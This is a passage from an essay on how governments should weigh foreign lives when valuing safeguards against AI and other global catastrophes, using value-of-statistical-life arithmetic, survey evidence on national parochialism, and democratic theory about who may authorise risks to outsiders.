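A measure that costs more than $646 billion passes only if w is above a break-even weight:

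break-even w = (cost − $646 billion) ÷ $17 trillion

Suppose the cut costs $1 trillion. Shulman and Thornley consider that too expensive for the United States alone, and if foreign lives count for nothing (w = 0), the benefits fall $354 billion short of the cost. But the cut passes once w exceeds about 0.02, so a government could count one American life as equal to 45 foreign lives and still justify the expense.

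Shulman and Thornley suggest that a coalition could pay for such a measure instead. If every member valued its citizens' lives at $7 million, countries with about 510 million people in total could share the $1 trillion without giving any weight to outsiders. But each country would gain almost as much by letting the others pay.

### A lower price for foreign deaths

The benefit to foreigners is smaller if the VSL depends on income. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) starts from an American value of $9.6 million and adjusts it in proportion to income. The resulting averages are $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income countries, and $6.4 million for high-income countries. Values for single countries run from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda, so an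 agency that used them would value one Bermudan life as much as about 400 Burundian lives.

If each foreign death counts for an eighth of $7 million, in line with average foreign income at market exchange rates, preventing 4.8 million of them is worth about $2.1 trillion. The break-even w for the $1 trillion measure then rises from 0.02 to about 0.17.

Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, prefer a method in which the VSL falls faster than income. But they measure income by what it buys locally, which puts the foreign average at about a quarter of the American level. At that income, the two differences roughly cancel out, so the VSL is again about an eighth of the American value. They designed the method for policies carried out in poorer countries, not for deciding what a rich country may do to those countries.

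An agency that adjusts for income and then applies a w below 1 discounts foreign lives twice, and its total discount is the product of the two. With a w of 0.1, it gives the average foreign death one-eightieth of the weight of an American death and rejects the $1 trillion measure.

### A source state of 5 million people

Suppose the source state is a rich country of 5 million people that also values a citizen's life at $7 million. The same cut in risk would save 2,750 of its citizens in expectation, a benefit worth about $10 billion after discounting. The benefit to foreigners would be about $17.6 trillion.

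The protection is worth about $2,000 per citizen, the same as in the United States. But the $400 billion package would cost each American about $1,200 and each citizen of the small state $80,000.

A small state that gave foreign lives no weight (w = 0) would reject safeguards that achieved the cut for $20 billion. The break-even weight is about 0.0006, so a government that valued one citizen as much as 1,700 foreigners would still require them. But the safeguards would cost $4,000 per citizen, which gives the small state a much stronger claim to other countries' help than the United States has.

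Middle-sized countries have a similar problem. Britain's population is about a fifth of America's, and its government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million. By the same method, the 0.1-point cut would be worth about $50 billion to Britain, an eighth of the package's cost.

The two main countries developing frontier AI, the United States and China, are both large. China has a lower VSL than the United States but over four times as many people. At Viscusi and Masterman's average VSL for upper-middle-income countries, the cut in risk would be worth about $470 billion to China, not far below the American figure. The small-state case matters more for hazards such as laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, which many countries can do.

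### Where the weight decides the outcome

The table gives the break-even w for a measure that cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 points, at four different costs:

| Cost | United States, same VSL for all | United States, foreign VSL one-eighth | State of 5 million, same VSL for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Passes at 0 | Passes at 0 | 0.0006 |
| $400 billion | Passes at 0 | Passes at 0 | 0.02 |
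| $1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| $5 trillion | 0.26 | Fails even at 1 | 0.28 |

The weight given to foreign lives matters only when a measure costs more than it is worth to the state's own citizens but less than it is worth to the whole world. With the same VSL for everyone, that range starts at $646 billion for the United States and $10 billion for the small state. A large state that might lose hundreds of millions of its own people can therefore justify most proposed safeguards by the benefit to its own citizens alone, while for the small state the case for almost every serious safeguard depends on how much weight it gives foreign lives.

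The weight can also affect which parts of a package a government keeps, even when the package passes as a whole. Suppose the more cost-effective half of the $400 billion package provides 0.08 points of the cut and the other half only 0.02 points. The second half is worth about $129 billion to Americans but costs $200 billion. A government with a w of 0 would drop it, and one with a w above about 0.02 would keep it. Even a large state is therefore likely to do too little to reduce the risk if it ignores foreigners.

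### Disputed probabilities

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade, if it is constant. Ord's AI estimate dates from 2020, and he assumed only an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, which now looks slow.

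The benefit depends on how much a measure lowers the risk, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. Shulman and Thornley argue for the 0.1-point cut by imagining many worlds that fit the evidence about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but it is their judgement.

Their package would remove about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk is a tenth of their estimate and the package still removes a twentieth of it, the benefit to Americans falls to $65 billion. The $400 billion package then fails at a w of 0 and breaks even at a w of about 0.2. If the true risk is a hundredth of their estimate, the package fails even at a w of 1. Two officials who give foreign lives the same weight can therefore disagree about the package because they estimate the risk differently, and the choice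 of weight matters more for a moderately sceptical government than for an alarmed one.

Experts may disagree about the odds partly because they are answering different questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that estimates of extinction risk can assume different time horizons, safeguards and chances of recovery. Averaging them may not give the risk under any one set of assumptions.

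The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, objects to regulating AI for existential risk because AI's benefits are certain and there is "no consensus" about the danger. A lack of consensus doesn't justify setting the probability of catastrophe at zero. But a rule that delayed valuable AI could cost trillions of dollars, which would put it in the lower rows of the table, where the weight given to foreign lives matters.

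### Unequal exposure

The assumption that everyone is equally exposed is safe for human extinction but not for lesser catastrophes. In a nuclear war, Americans would be more likely than most people to die in the explosions. In the famine that might follow, a rich country that exports food could probably feed itself for longer than a poor one that imports it.

At a w of 0, the $400 billion package fails if an American's chance of dying is less than about 62 percent of the average person's. If that chance is a tenth of the average and the total number of deaths stays the same, the benefit to Americans is only $65 billion. Even then, a w of 0.02 would justify the package because so many foreigners would die.

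A state can also reduce its own exposure, for example by stockpiling vaccines for its citizens alone. This protects them from a pandemic that its own laboratories might start, and weakens its selfish reason to regulate those laboratories. A government that gives foreign lives little weight (a low w) might prefer stockpiling to a safety rule whenever stockpiling is cheaper.

### Putting a price on mass death

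Robinson and colleagues stress that the VSL is not the value of preventing a certain death, because it comes from small risks. This is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley, because they multiply the VSL by a small change in risk. Cutting each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points is worth $3,850 to her before discounting, which most Americans could pay.

A farmer who earns $1,000 a year could not pay $3,850. Using the American VSL for her is therefore a moral decision to count her death the same as an American's, not an estimate of what she would pay.

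The estimated benefit to Americans also depends on how lives are valued. When Shulman and Thornley instead used $100,000 for each year of healthy life, a common kind of measure in medicine, the benefit came to $412 billion, only $12 billion more than the package's cost. They suggest that preventing deaths in a catastrophe might be worth more than preventing deaths on the road, since British and American officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer, which is a more unpleasant way to die.

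The judge Richard Posner used a far lower figure of $50,000 a life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses two methods, one of them based on Posner's figure, to price human extinction at between $487 trillion and $600 trillion. At $7 million a life, today's population would be worth about a hundred times as much. At $50,000, the 0.1-point cut would be worth only about $126 billion to the whole world, and the package would fail however much weight foreign lives received.

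None of these prices covers the loss of future generations, or any constraint on exposing people to such a risk in the first place.

### Jones on spending against AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches even larger figures by a different method. He starts from Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it infected and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's output. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average annual output per person. Nobody could pay several such sums at once, so in Jones's model each additional dollar is harder to give up than the last.

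In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.1 percent, the best policy is to spend nothing.

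Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a related model and also finds that society should give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a very small long-run risk of extinction.

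These figures depend heavily on guesses about what money can achieve, and Jones's model doesn't cover what to buy. But they support Shulman and Thornley on the main point, because Jones's main case is based only on people's concern for their own survival and gives no weight to foreigners or future generations.

We can add foreigners to Jones's main case by treating it as a description of the United States and valuing foreign lives in American dollars. The best level of spending then rises from about 16 percent of output to just under 30 percent at a w of 0.1, and to nearly half at a w of 1. At any of these weights, the United States should spend far more than it does now.

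The answer is very different for a small country, because the reduction in risk in Jones's model depends on total spending, and even a small country's whole output would buy little safety. With his other figures unchanged, a country of fewer than about 80 million people that ignored foreigners would do best to spend nothing. A country of 5 million would begin to spend once its w reached about 0.01. These results apply to a country paying for safety research, not to one that could remove much of the danger by closing one of its own laboratories.

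## How citizens weigh foreign lives in surveys and experiments

Most people care more about compatriots than about foreigners, but few care nothing for foreigners. Estimates of the difference vary widely. When people divide money between a compatriot and a foreigner, their choices imply a w of roughly 0.6. When Americans choose between losing their own soldiers and killing Afghan villagers, about half choose as if w were below 0.03. The safeguards in the regulator example are worth their $20 billion cost only if w is above about 0.16, so they would be justified at 0.6 but not at 0.03.

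### Dividing money between a compatriot and a foreigner

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) used the 2020 Gallup World Poll to survey 63,788 people in 60 countries, which hold 85 percent of the world's population. Interviewers asked them to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a similar amount scaled to local incomes, and had to give it all away. In one question, respondents split the money between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world, with the same standard of living. The foreigner's share averaged 37.5 percent across countries.

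To turn such a share into a weight, the three economists assume that people want to do the most good, counting each recipient's benefit according to how much they care about that recipient. They also assume that money does less good the more of it someone gets, so that a person's hundredth dollar is worth a hundredth as much as the first. Someone who cares more about the compatriot will then give her more, but only until the last dollar does as much weighted good for either recipient. At that point the two shares are in proportion to the two weights:

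w = foreigner's share ÷ compatriot's share

A split of 60 to 40 in the compatriot's favour gives a w of 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. The average split of 62.5 to 37.5 gives 0.60.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If it does so at the faster rate behind the income weights in the 2023 Circular A-4, the ratio has to be raised to the power of 1.4:

| Given to the foreigner, out of $1,000 | w by the formula | w if money loses value faster |
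|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 | 1 |
| $400 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| $375 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| $250 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| $100 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The formula also leaves out what the recipients already own. If each had $10,000 and respondents took this into account, a gift of $625 would be nearly as useful per dollar as a gift of $375. A slight preference for the compatriot would then explain the average split, and w would be about 0.98. The survey is therefore better evidence that people favour compatriots than of how much they favour them.

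An average may also match almost no one's actual choice. If half a country divided the money equally and the other half gave the foreigner $250, the average gift would be $375, but nobody would have the w of 0.60 that this average implies. The survey found a somewhat similar split. Across all its questions, including some about relatives and neighbours, people divided the money equally in half of their decisions and gave the more distant person nothing in 15 percent.

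Responses also differed by country, but a respondent's country explained only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. On a measure that combines all the questions, people gave the more distant person about 26 percent in China, among the lowest figures, and 46 percent in Ethiopia. The United States was in the top third. People in richer countries were no more generous to foreigners than people in poorer ones.

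Some respondents evidently misunderstood the task, since in 11 percent of decisions they gave more to the distant person than to the closer one. The people who gave strangers the most were less likely to say they had recently helped a stranger. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers were the opposite of what respondents meant, and reversed those of 6.8 percent of respondents. Most of their results barely change without this correction.

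People's private generosity may also fail to predict what they want from their government. The survey asked respondents how strongly they agreed that the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), the average answer stayed between about 1.3 and 1.7, even among people who had divided the money equally. Like Goodin, these people may want governments to divide the work, without valuing foreigners less.

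### Cooperation when nobody is watching

The $1,000 was hypothetical, and people might be less generous with real money. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, an experiment with 18,411 people. Each participant received ten tokens and chose how many to give to a partner, who received double that amount and faced the same choice. Together, they would earn the most if both gave everything, but each could earn more individually by keeping their tokens.

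People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or to partners of unknown nationality. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries. It was fairly small, about a fifth of the typical variation between individuals. It was the same size when participants knew their choices would stay private. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid some participants according to their choices, and these participants favoured compatriots just as much as the others did.

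This is reassuring about small sums, but it doesn't show how people would behave if protecting foreigners cost them a lot. The game also partly measures trust. Participants expected compatriots to give more, so someone who cared equally about both partners might still have given less to the foreigner.

### Trading lives in war

Most studies with direct questions about deaths are about war. In August 2014, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had a large representative sample of Americans read invented news stories about Afghanistan, as they describe in OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force*. In one story, the army has found a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in a village. It can shell the village, killing 200 Afghan civilians but no Americans, or send soldiers from house to house, in which case no civilians will die but some Americans will.

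When the assault would kill five soldiers, 49.5 percent of respondents preferred to shell the village, and when it would kill 50, nearly three-quarters did. Someone who wants to minimise weighted deaths will shell the village to save five soldiers only if w is below 5 ÷ 200, or 0.025, and to save 50 only if w is below 0.25. On this reading, about half of Americans valued one soldier's life above the lives of 40 Afghan civilians, and only about a quarter had a w above 0.25. If they applied the same weights to the regulator example, at most about half would want the safeguards.

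They might well apply different weights. The soldiers are risking their lives on the country's behalf, and readers may have suspected the villagers of helping the Taliban. *Weighing Lives in War*, another experiment by Sagan and Valentino, deals with both complications. It compares foreign civilians with American civilians, and Americans were still significantly more willing to accept the foreigners' deaths as a side effect of destroying an important target. But they were less willing to accept the deaths of Indians, whose country was neutral, than those of Afghans. Part of the discount on Afghan lives therefore seems to come from the war rather than from foreignness.

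Alliances also matter. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement*, reports of civilian deaths make Americans more willing to get involved in a conflict, but only if the victims come from an allied country. A single w for all foreigners can't capture the distinctions many Americans evidently make between, say, Canadians, Bolivians and Afghans.

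Whether soldiers consented to the risk also matters to people. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino compared attitudes in the United States, Britain and Israel. According to ELAC's summary, *New Article* (2022), Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put protecting their own forces before sparing foreign civilians. Israelis were also more nationalistic and less inclined to think that their soldiers had consented to the risk. In a technological catastrophe, neither citizens nor foreigners have volunteered, so consent is no longer a reason to ask citizens to bear more of the danger.

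Citizens still give foreign deaths some weight. Johns and Davies, in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, ran four experiments with representative samples, two in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain alone. Support for military action was always lower when more foreign civilians would die. The number of deaths mattered much more than the victims' religion or how sympathetically the story portrayed them. As Johns and Davies note, killing civilians can also lose a country allies and make a war harder to win, so the results don't prove that respondents cared about the victims for their own sake.

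Actual deaths may affect public opinion less than hypothetical deaths in a survey. In 1991 the American air force bombed a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. Johns and Davies report that 92 percent of Americans in one poll knew of the attack, yet support for the war did not fall.

### Sharing vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could ask people about saving foreigners rather than about killing them. In April 2021, Nair and Peyton (2022), in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, showed 1,751 Americans pairs of people who needed a vaccine and asked who should get it. They randomly varied each candidate's country, age, job and medical risk. Being American rather than foreign raised a candidate's chance of selection by 20 percentage points. Having a high rather than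 a low risk of serious illness raised it by almost exactly the same amount, so respondents chose low-risk Americans about as often as high-risk foreigners.

That near-tie doesn't determine w, because the study gave no probabilities. If respondents thought a high-risk patient was twice as likely to die without the vaccine, they were treating w as about 0.5, but if they thought she was ten times as likely to die, w was about 0.1.

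*How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* (Steinert, Sternberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 6,030 people in six European countries who wanted a vaccine and had not yet had one. Respondents chose whether a compatriot or someone in a poor country should get a vaccine. With other characteristics equal, respondents in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden favoured the foreigner, while Germans favoured the compatriot. In one pairing, 83 percent chose a foreigner at strongly increased risk over a compatriot of the same age at no increased risk.

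The survey described the foreigner's health system as poor and the compatriot's as good, so a respondent who valued both lives equally had a reason to help the foreigner, who was more likely to die without the vaccine. We therefore can't conclude from this result that the French set w above 1.

Timing could explain some of the German result. The researchers questioned Germans in April 2021, at the height of a wave of infections, and everyone else in June, when there were few cases. By that autumn, first doses were no longer scarce and Germans were being offered boosters. *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 2,019 Germans, found that 48 percent wanted to send doses to less developed countries and 33 percent wanted to keep them as boosters at home. *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Geissler,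 Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that most of the more than 10,000 Germans surveyed opposed the unequal distribution of vaccines between countries. People who would give compatriots their first doses before foreigners may still want foreigners to get a first dose before compatriots get a third. A regulator weighing foreign lives against a modest domestic cost faces a choice closer to the one about boosters.

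### Paying for global policies

Majorities also say they would accept policies that cost them money and help people abroad. The most thorough test concerns a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to polluters and share the proceeds equally among all the world's adults. People in rich countries would lose money on average. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a survey of 8,000 people in five Western countries who were told about this cost. The plan still had the support of 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans.

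People might say this only to look generous, so the researchers checked in two ways. First, they showed people a list of policies and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Comparing answers for lists with and without the climate plan let the researchers estimate its support without anyone revealing an opinion of it. That estimate was not significantly lower than the share who backed the plan openly. The researchers also asked people to sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state's office. Support stayed about the same in the United States and fell by seven points in Europe, to 69 percent.

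The support therefore seems sincere, but it is not simply concern for foreigners. When people explained their views in their own words, they mentioned the plan's effect on the climate more than its effect on global poverty, and a stable climate benefits them too. Support may also be fragile, since a mock negative media campaign cut it by 11 points. A fall of that size would leave the plan without a majority in the United States.

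Most people in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, also support sending money abroad. According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), 73.5 percent say that rich countries should give 0.5 percent of their output to the governments of poor ones, and 59.5 percent say they would donate 0.5 percent of their own income. By comparison, the safeguards in the regulator example would cost the United States less than 0.1 percent of a year's output.

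But people may approve of such policies without caring much whether they happen. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in 11 countries. Asked whom they have in mind when they vote, 45 percent chose all humans or all sentient beings and 32 percent chose their fellow citizens. Yet when asked to name important issues that politicians neglect, hardly any respondents mentioned global inequality. The respondents' chief concern was the cost of living.

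Cost also matters when people compare specific proposals. Nair and Peyton asked Americans to choose between possible international agreements on vaccines. An agreement that cost each household $20 was 18 percentage points less likely to win support than one that cost $1. An agreement that included 170 countries was 11 points more likely to win support than one that included 20. The $20 billion of safeguards comes to about $170 per household. Voters might therefore resist paying for them directly, but might resist less if other countries shared the cost.

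### Harming foreigners and failing to help them

None of these studies compares harming foreigners with failing to help them while holding everything else constant. The war experiments involve killing, the vaccine experiments involve rescue, and the division of $1,000 involves neither.

Americans discounted foreigners more steeply when their own army would do the killing than when they were choosing whom to help, which appears to be the reverse of what most statists would recommend. But the war scenarios also included an enemy, a military target and soldiers in danger, any of which could account for the difference.

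Evidence conflicts on whether people object more to killing when it is deliberate. In another of Sagan and Valentino's scenarios, the air force can use a small strike that kills 20 villagers or a large one that kills 500 and is twice as likely to destroy the target. Nearly two-thirds of respondents preferred the large strike even when it deliberately targeted civilian homes to frighten other villages, and support was no lower than when the deaths were a side effect. But Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes research by Roblin in which Americans' support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. A developer's risk to foreigners is usually foreseeable but not intended, so Roblin's middle category is the most relevant.

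Fabre's survey suggests that people in rich countries think of their duties to foreigners mainly as duties to aid. Most agreed that helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority thought it was their countries' historical responsibility, and reparations for slavery and colonialism lacked majority support overall. Respondents may have doubted that their countries caused today's poverty, or that they themselves should answer for what earlier generations did. Neither doubt would apply to a danger that companies in their own country are creating now.

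The studies also do not cover AI or accidents with any other technology. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland's runaway-cart experiments did separate doing harm from allowing and enabling it, but they did not involve the victim's nationality.

An experiment could combine the two questions. Researchers could describe safeguards that would save 500 people at home and 9,500 abroad, vary the price, and tell some respondents that the danger comes from a natural virus and others that it comes from companies in their own country. If people believe in a stricter duty not to harm, they should accept a higher price when the companies are to blame. Leaving out the foreign deaths for some respondents could also show how much of the support depended on them.

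### Preferences and moral judgements

Sagan and Valentino found that many Americans valued compatriots' lives much more highly than foreigners' lives, even though they recognised that doing so was morally problematic. A government that based w on these people's choices would be adopting a weight that they themselves had doubts about.

When people divided money, their choices were much closer to their moral judgements. Cappelen and colleagues asked half of their respondents how they would divide the $1,000 if they did what they thought was morally right. Across all the questions, this lowered the average share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points, from about 63 percent. Many people evidently believe that it is right to favour a compatriot with a gift, and most moral philosophers would permit this because the money is the giver's and the foreigner had no claim to it.

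Citizens seem to want their governments to give foreigners some weight. The survey evidence for this is fairly good, because it comes from many countries and several kinds of question. It counts against the strong realists' claim that a government, as its citizens' agent, must ignore foreigners.

This evidence is much weaker support for any particular discount. Even a perfect measure of Americans' preferences would leave out the people abroad whom American companies endanger. In Romano and colleagues' game, Bolivians also gave more to compatriots than to others, but few people would conclude from this that Bolivia may expose Americans to a greater risk of death than it would accept for its own people.

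## What a democratic mandate over frontier AI can and cannot authorise

Elected officials answer to voters, and foreigners don't vote. Citizens seem to want their government to give foreigners some weight, but a democrat may ask why it should give them more weight than its voters do.

### The democratic objection

Goldsmith (2003), in *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty*, gives this objection an institutional form. He does not attack cosmopolitanism itself or claim that states never act for the sake of others. His argument is roughly this:

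1. Liberal democracy is the least bad form of government we have.
2. The institutions that make it work cannot easily produce policies that help foreigners at a net cost to citizens.
3. What a democracy owes foreigners depends on what its institutions can realistically do.
4. So a democracy's duties to foreigners are limited.

Lack of public support is only one obstacle in step 2. An American treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so senators from 17 of the 50 states can block it.

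The cosmopolitans Goldsmith criticises include the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks individuals are too selfish, too easily misled and too busy to build a just world by acting separately, and so assigns much of the job to institutions. Goldsmith replies that cosmopolitans want liberal democracy but also want more concern for outsiders than it can easily deliver.

Step 3 is the weakest, because institutions may have a duty to do something even if they can't easily do it. Parliaments elected only by men found it hard to give women the vote, but that didn't weaken women's claim to it.

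The objection also covers less than it seems to. Goldsmith discusses treaties that bring citizens no net benefit, and humanitarian interventions in which they spend money and lose lives. Both are forms of aid. A safety rule for American developers needs no treaty or military action, and it is meant to stop companies from endangering people. Goldsmith also does not object to helping foreigners when doing so serves the national interest.

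### What voters cannot authorise

A government, like any other agent, may not do for its voters what they have no right to do themselves, even if it has won a vote.

The political theorist Joseph Carens separates who may make a decision from whether the decision is morally acceptable. In his chapter of *Membership within and beyond Borders* (Fung and Gray 2024), he says that a democracy can include everyone it should and still act unjustly. "Some options should be off the table," he writes. For example, he thinks a state may not strip temporary foreign workers of certain rights even if they agree, because desperate people will agree to almost anything.

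Goodin (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in *Democratically Binding*. He thinks that even in an ideal world, democracy should limit what people may vote on, though it need not limit who gets a vote.

Suppose a country with 5 million voters holds a referendum on building a chemical plant beside its border. The plant would make the country richer. The wind blows across the border, so the only people in danger are a million adults on the other side, each of whom would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Voters approve the plant by 3.5 million to 1.5 million.

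The referendum shows that the citizens want the plant, and it gives the government authority to spend their taxes on it. But it does nothing for the people across the border, who would face the same danger and have the same complaint if a dictator had approved the plant.

Giving them a vote would not necessarily protect them either. If all million voted against the plant, voters would still approve it by 3.5 million to 2.5 million. If there were 3 million of them, the plant would be rejected by a million votes. The danger to each person is the same in both cases, and it is hard to see why that danger should be acceptable only when fewer people face it.

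This reply to the democratic objection doesn't show which risks wrong people. If the plant gave each neighbour a 1 in 100 million chance of death, and factories on their side imposed similar risks in return, the voters could probably approve it. Voters may choose among the permissible options, for example by deciding which precautions to take and who pays for them.

A president who wins an election by promising to beat China at AI has a mandate to spend Americans' taxes on data centres, but winning does not mean that foreigners have consented to a 2 percent chance of catastrophe.

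Many democracies already limit majorities by letting judges strike down laws that violate rights. Jeremy Waldron thinks this is undemocratic because it gives unelected judges the last word, while Ronald Dworkin thought it could be democratic if it promoted the equality on which democracy rests. Bolivians and other foreigners abroad would gain little from judicial review in the United States, since the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

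### Everyone affected or everyone subject to the law

A democracy can't decide by vote who its voters should be, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) proposes to settle the matter with the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects.

Goodin rejects giving a vote only to people whom the decision actually affects. Under that rule, the neighbours of a proposed chemical plant would be entitled to vote only if the plant was approved, so nobody could tell whether they were entitled until the vote was over. He therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. Since a government could put almost anything on its agenda, he concludes that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided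 anywhere".

Goodin accepts that states can't give a vote to every outsider they affect, and proposes, as second best, that they compensate those outsiders under international law. Compensation might work for a polluted river, but it can't help people who die in an AI catastrophe.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that under this reading the principle can't serve its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of an electorate. It also asks why people with unequal stakes in a decision should have equal votes. Robert Dahl, who popularised the principle in 1970, saw how far it might reach. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote his story of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections.

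The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people subject to a state's laws. Goodin illustrates the difference with a fishing quota, which binds only domestic fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Similarly, an American AI safety rule binds developers in the United States, so under this principle a Bolivian has no claim to a say in it, however likely the developers' technology is to kill her.

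But states also make laws for people outside their borders. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray 2024), Goodin mentions laws that forbid anyone, anywhere in the world, to counterfeit a country's currency or plan terrorism against it. American law likewise forbids a Bolivian in La Paz to hack into a developer's computers. Under the all-subjected principle, she might therefore deserve a say in the hacking law but not in the safety rule, which matters far more to her.

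Laura Valentini, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, rejects both principles as general answers to the question of who should decide. She borrows an example from Robert Nozick, in which several men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect them deeply, and she should be sensitive to their feelings, but they have no right to vote on it. Valentini thinks affected interests usually bear on how people should decide, not on who should decide.

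On this view, a regulator could count Bolivian deaths without giving Bolivians a vote. But unlike the woman, who is deciding about her own life, a source state is deciding partly about the lives of Bolivians. Officials who answer only to Americans may also be careless when they estimate harm to people who can't remove them from office.

Outsiders can have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray discuss Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries gain and others suffer worse storms. Because the losers have no lawful way to influence the project, they send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray mention milder forms of influence, such as a right to speak at a public hearing or a requirement that decision-makers review how their choices affect outsiders. They also suggest treating the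 all-affected principle as a "tripwire": if a decision badly harms people who have no influence over it, something may be wrong and needs investigating.

In his 2024 chapter, Goodin proposes a new tier of government above the state, with limited powers, in which everyone affected, in any country, would have a vote. It would not handle local matters. He thinks giving each person one vote would be fair only if this tier dealt with many different matters, so that someone with little at stake in one would have more at stake in another. An assembly that dealt only with AI would not meet that condition, because Californians whose jobs depend on the industry would have more to lose from strict rules than most Bolivians, and there would be no other issues to offset the difference.

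Even a world electorate would have to respect other people's rights. If 5 billion people voted to accept a technology that endangered only the other 3 billion, the majority would be in the same position as the voters who approved the chemical plant.

### States as trustees

Some legal scholars think governments already have duties to people who cannot elect them. Eyal Benvenisti argued in 2013 that sovereigns are trustees of humanity, and Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent developed a similar theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). Strumia explains in *The Citizen as Other* (2024) that such theories treat states as joint trustees of the earth's surface on behalf of everyone. On this view, each state must consider outsiders' interests when it makes policy.

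This fits frontier AI fairly well. The United States controls the land where its developers build data centres and keeps everyone else from interfering with them. If it holds that control partly in trust for humanity, it can't run the territory as though only Americans mattered, though humanity can't dismiss it if it does. The theories require it to consider foreigners' interests, which rules out a w of 0, but they don't establish how far above 0 w should be.

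Strumia argues that citizens are also members of humanity, and that a state representing them should protect the interests they have as members. These include stable relations between countries and protection from threats to the whole planet. When the state protects its citizens from such threats, it also protects everyone else. She thinks the trustee theories instead treat foreigners as competitors of the citizens, so that duties to foreigners always come second.

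One of Strumia's examples is a Florida museum, once a holiday retreat for presidents, whose sign describes it as held in trust "for the citizens of the world". In her view, Florida should preserve it for Floridians as members of humanity, and the rest of the world will benefit as a result. Migration is a harder case. A state can't secure its citizens' freedom to move abroad unless other states let them in, so protecting that freedom gives it a reason to admit other states' citizens.

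The same reasoning could apply to AI. Americans are foreigners to the Chinese government, so they have an interest in a world where states don't endanger foreigners, and the US government can promote such a world by taking care itself. This argument may appeal to voters more than one from duty. It works best when a danger threatens everyone. If a government moved its nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean to spare its own people, their interests as members of humanity would protect the victims only indirectly.

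### What citizens would accept

Shulman and Thornley think that a democratic government's policy on catastrophes has to be acceptable to its citizens. They are replying to longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. Some longtermists argue that the loss would be overwhelming if future generations never existed. As a guide to policy, this view would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Most people would not accept such sacrifices because they care about future generations only to a limited extent.

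Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because the people who pay for the protection also benefit from it. Shulman and Thornley would let a government go further only where citizens are willing to pay out of altruism. Their main example is refuges that would help civilisation recover after a disaster. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade people to want such projects, but in politics they should stick to a policy that cost-benefit analysis supports.

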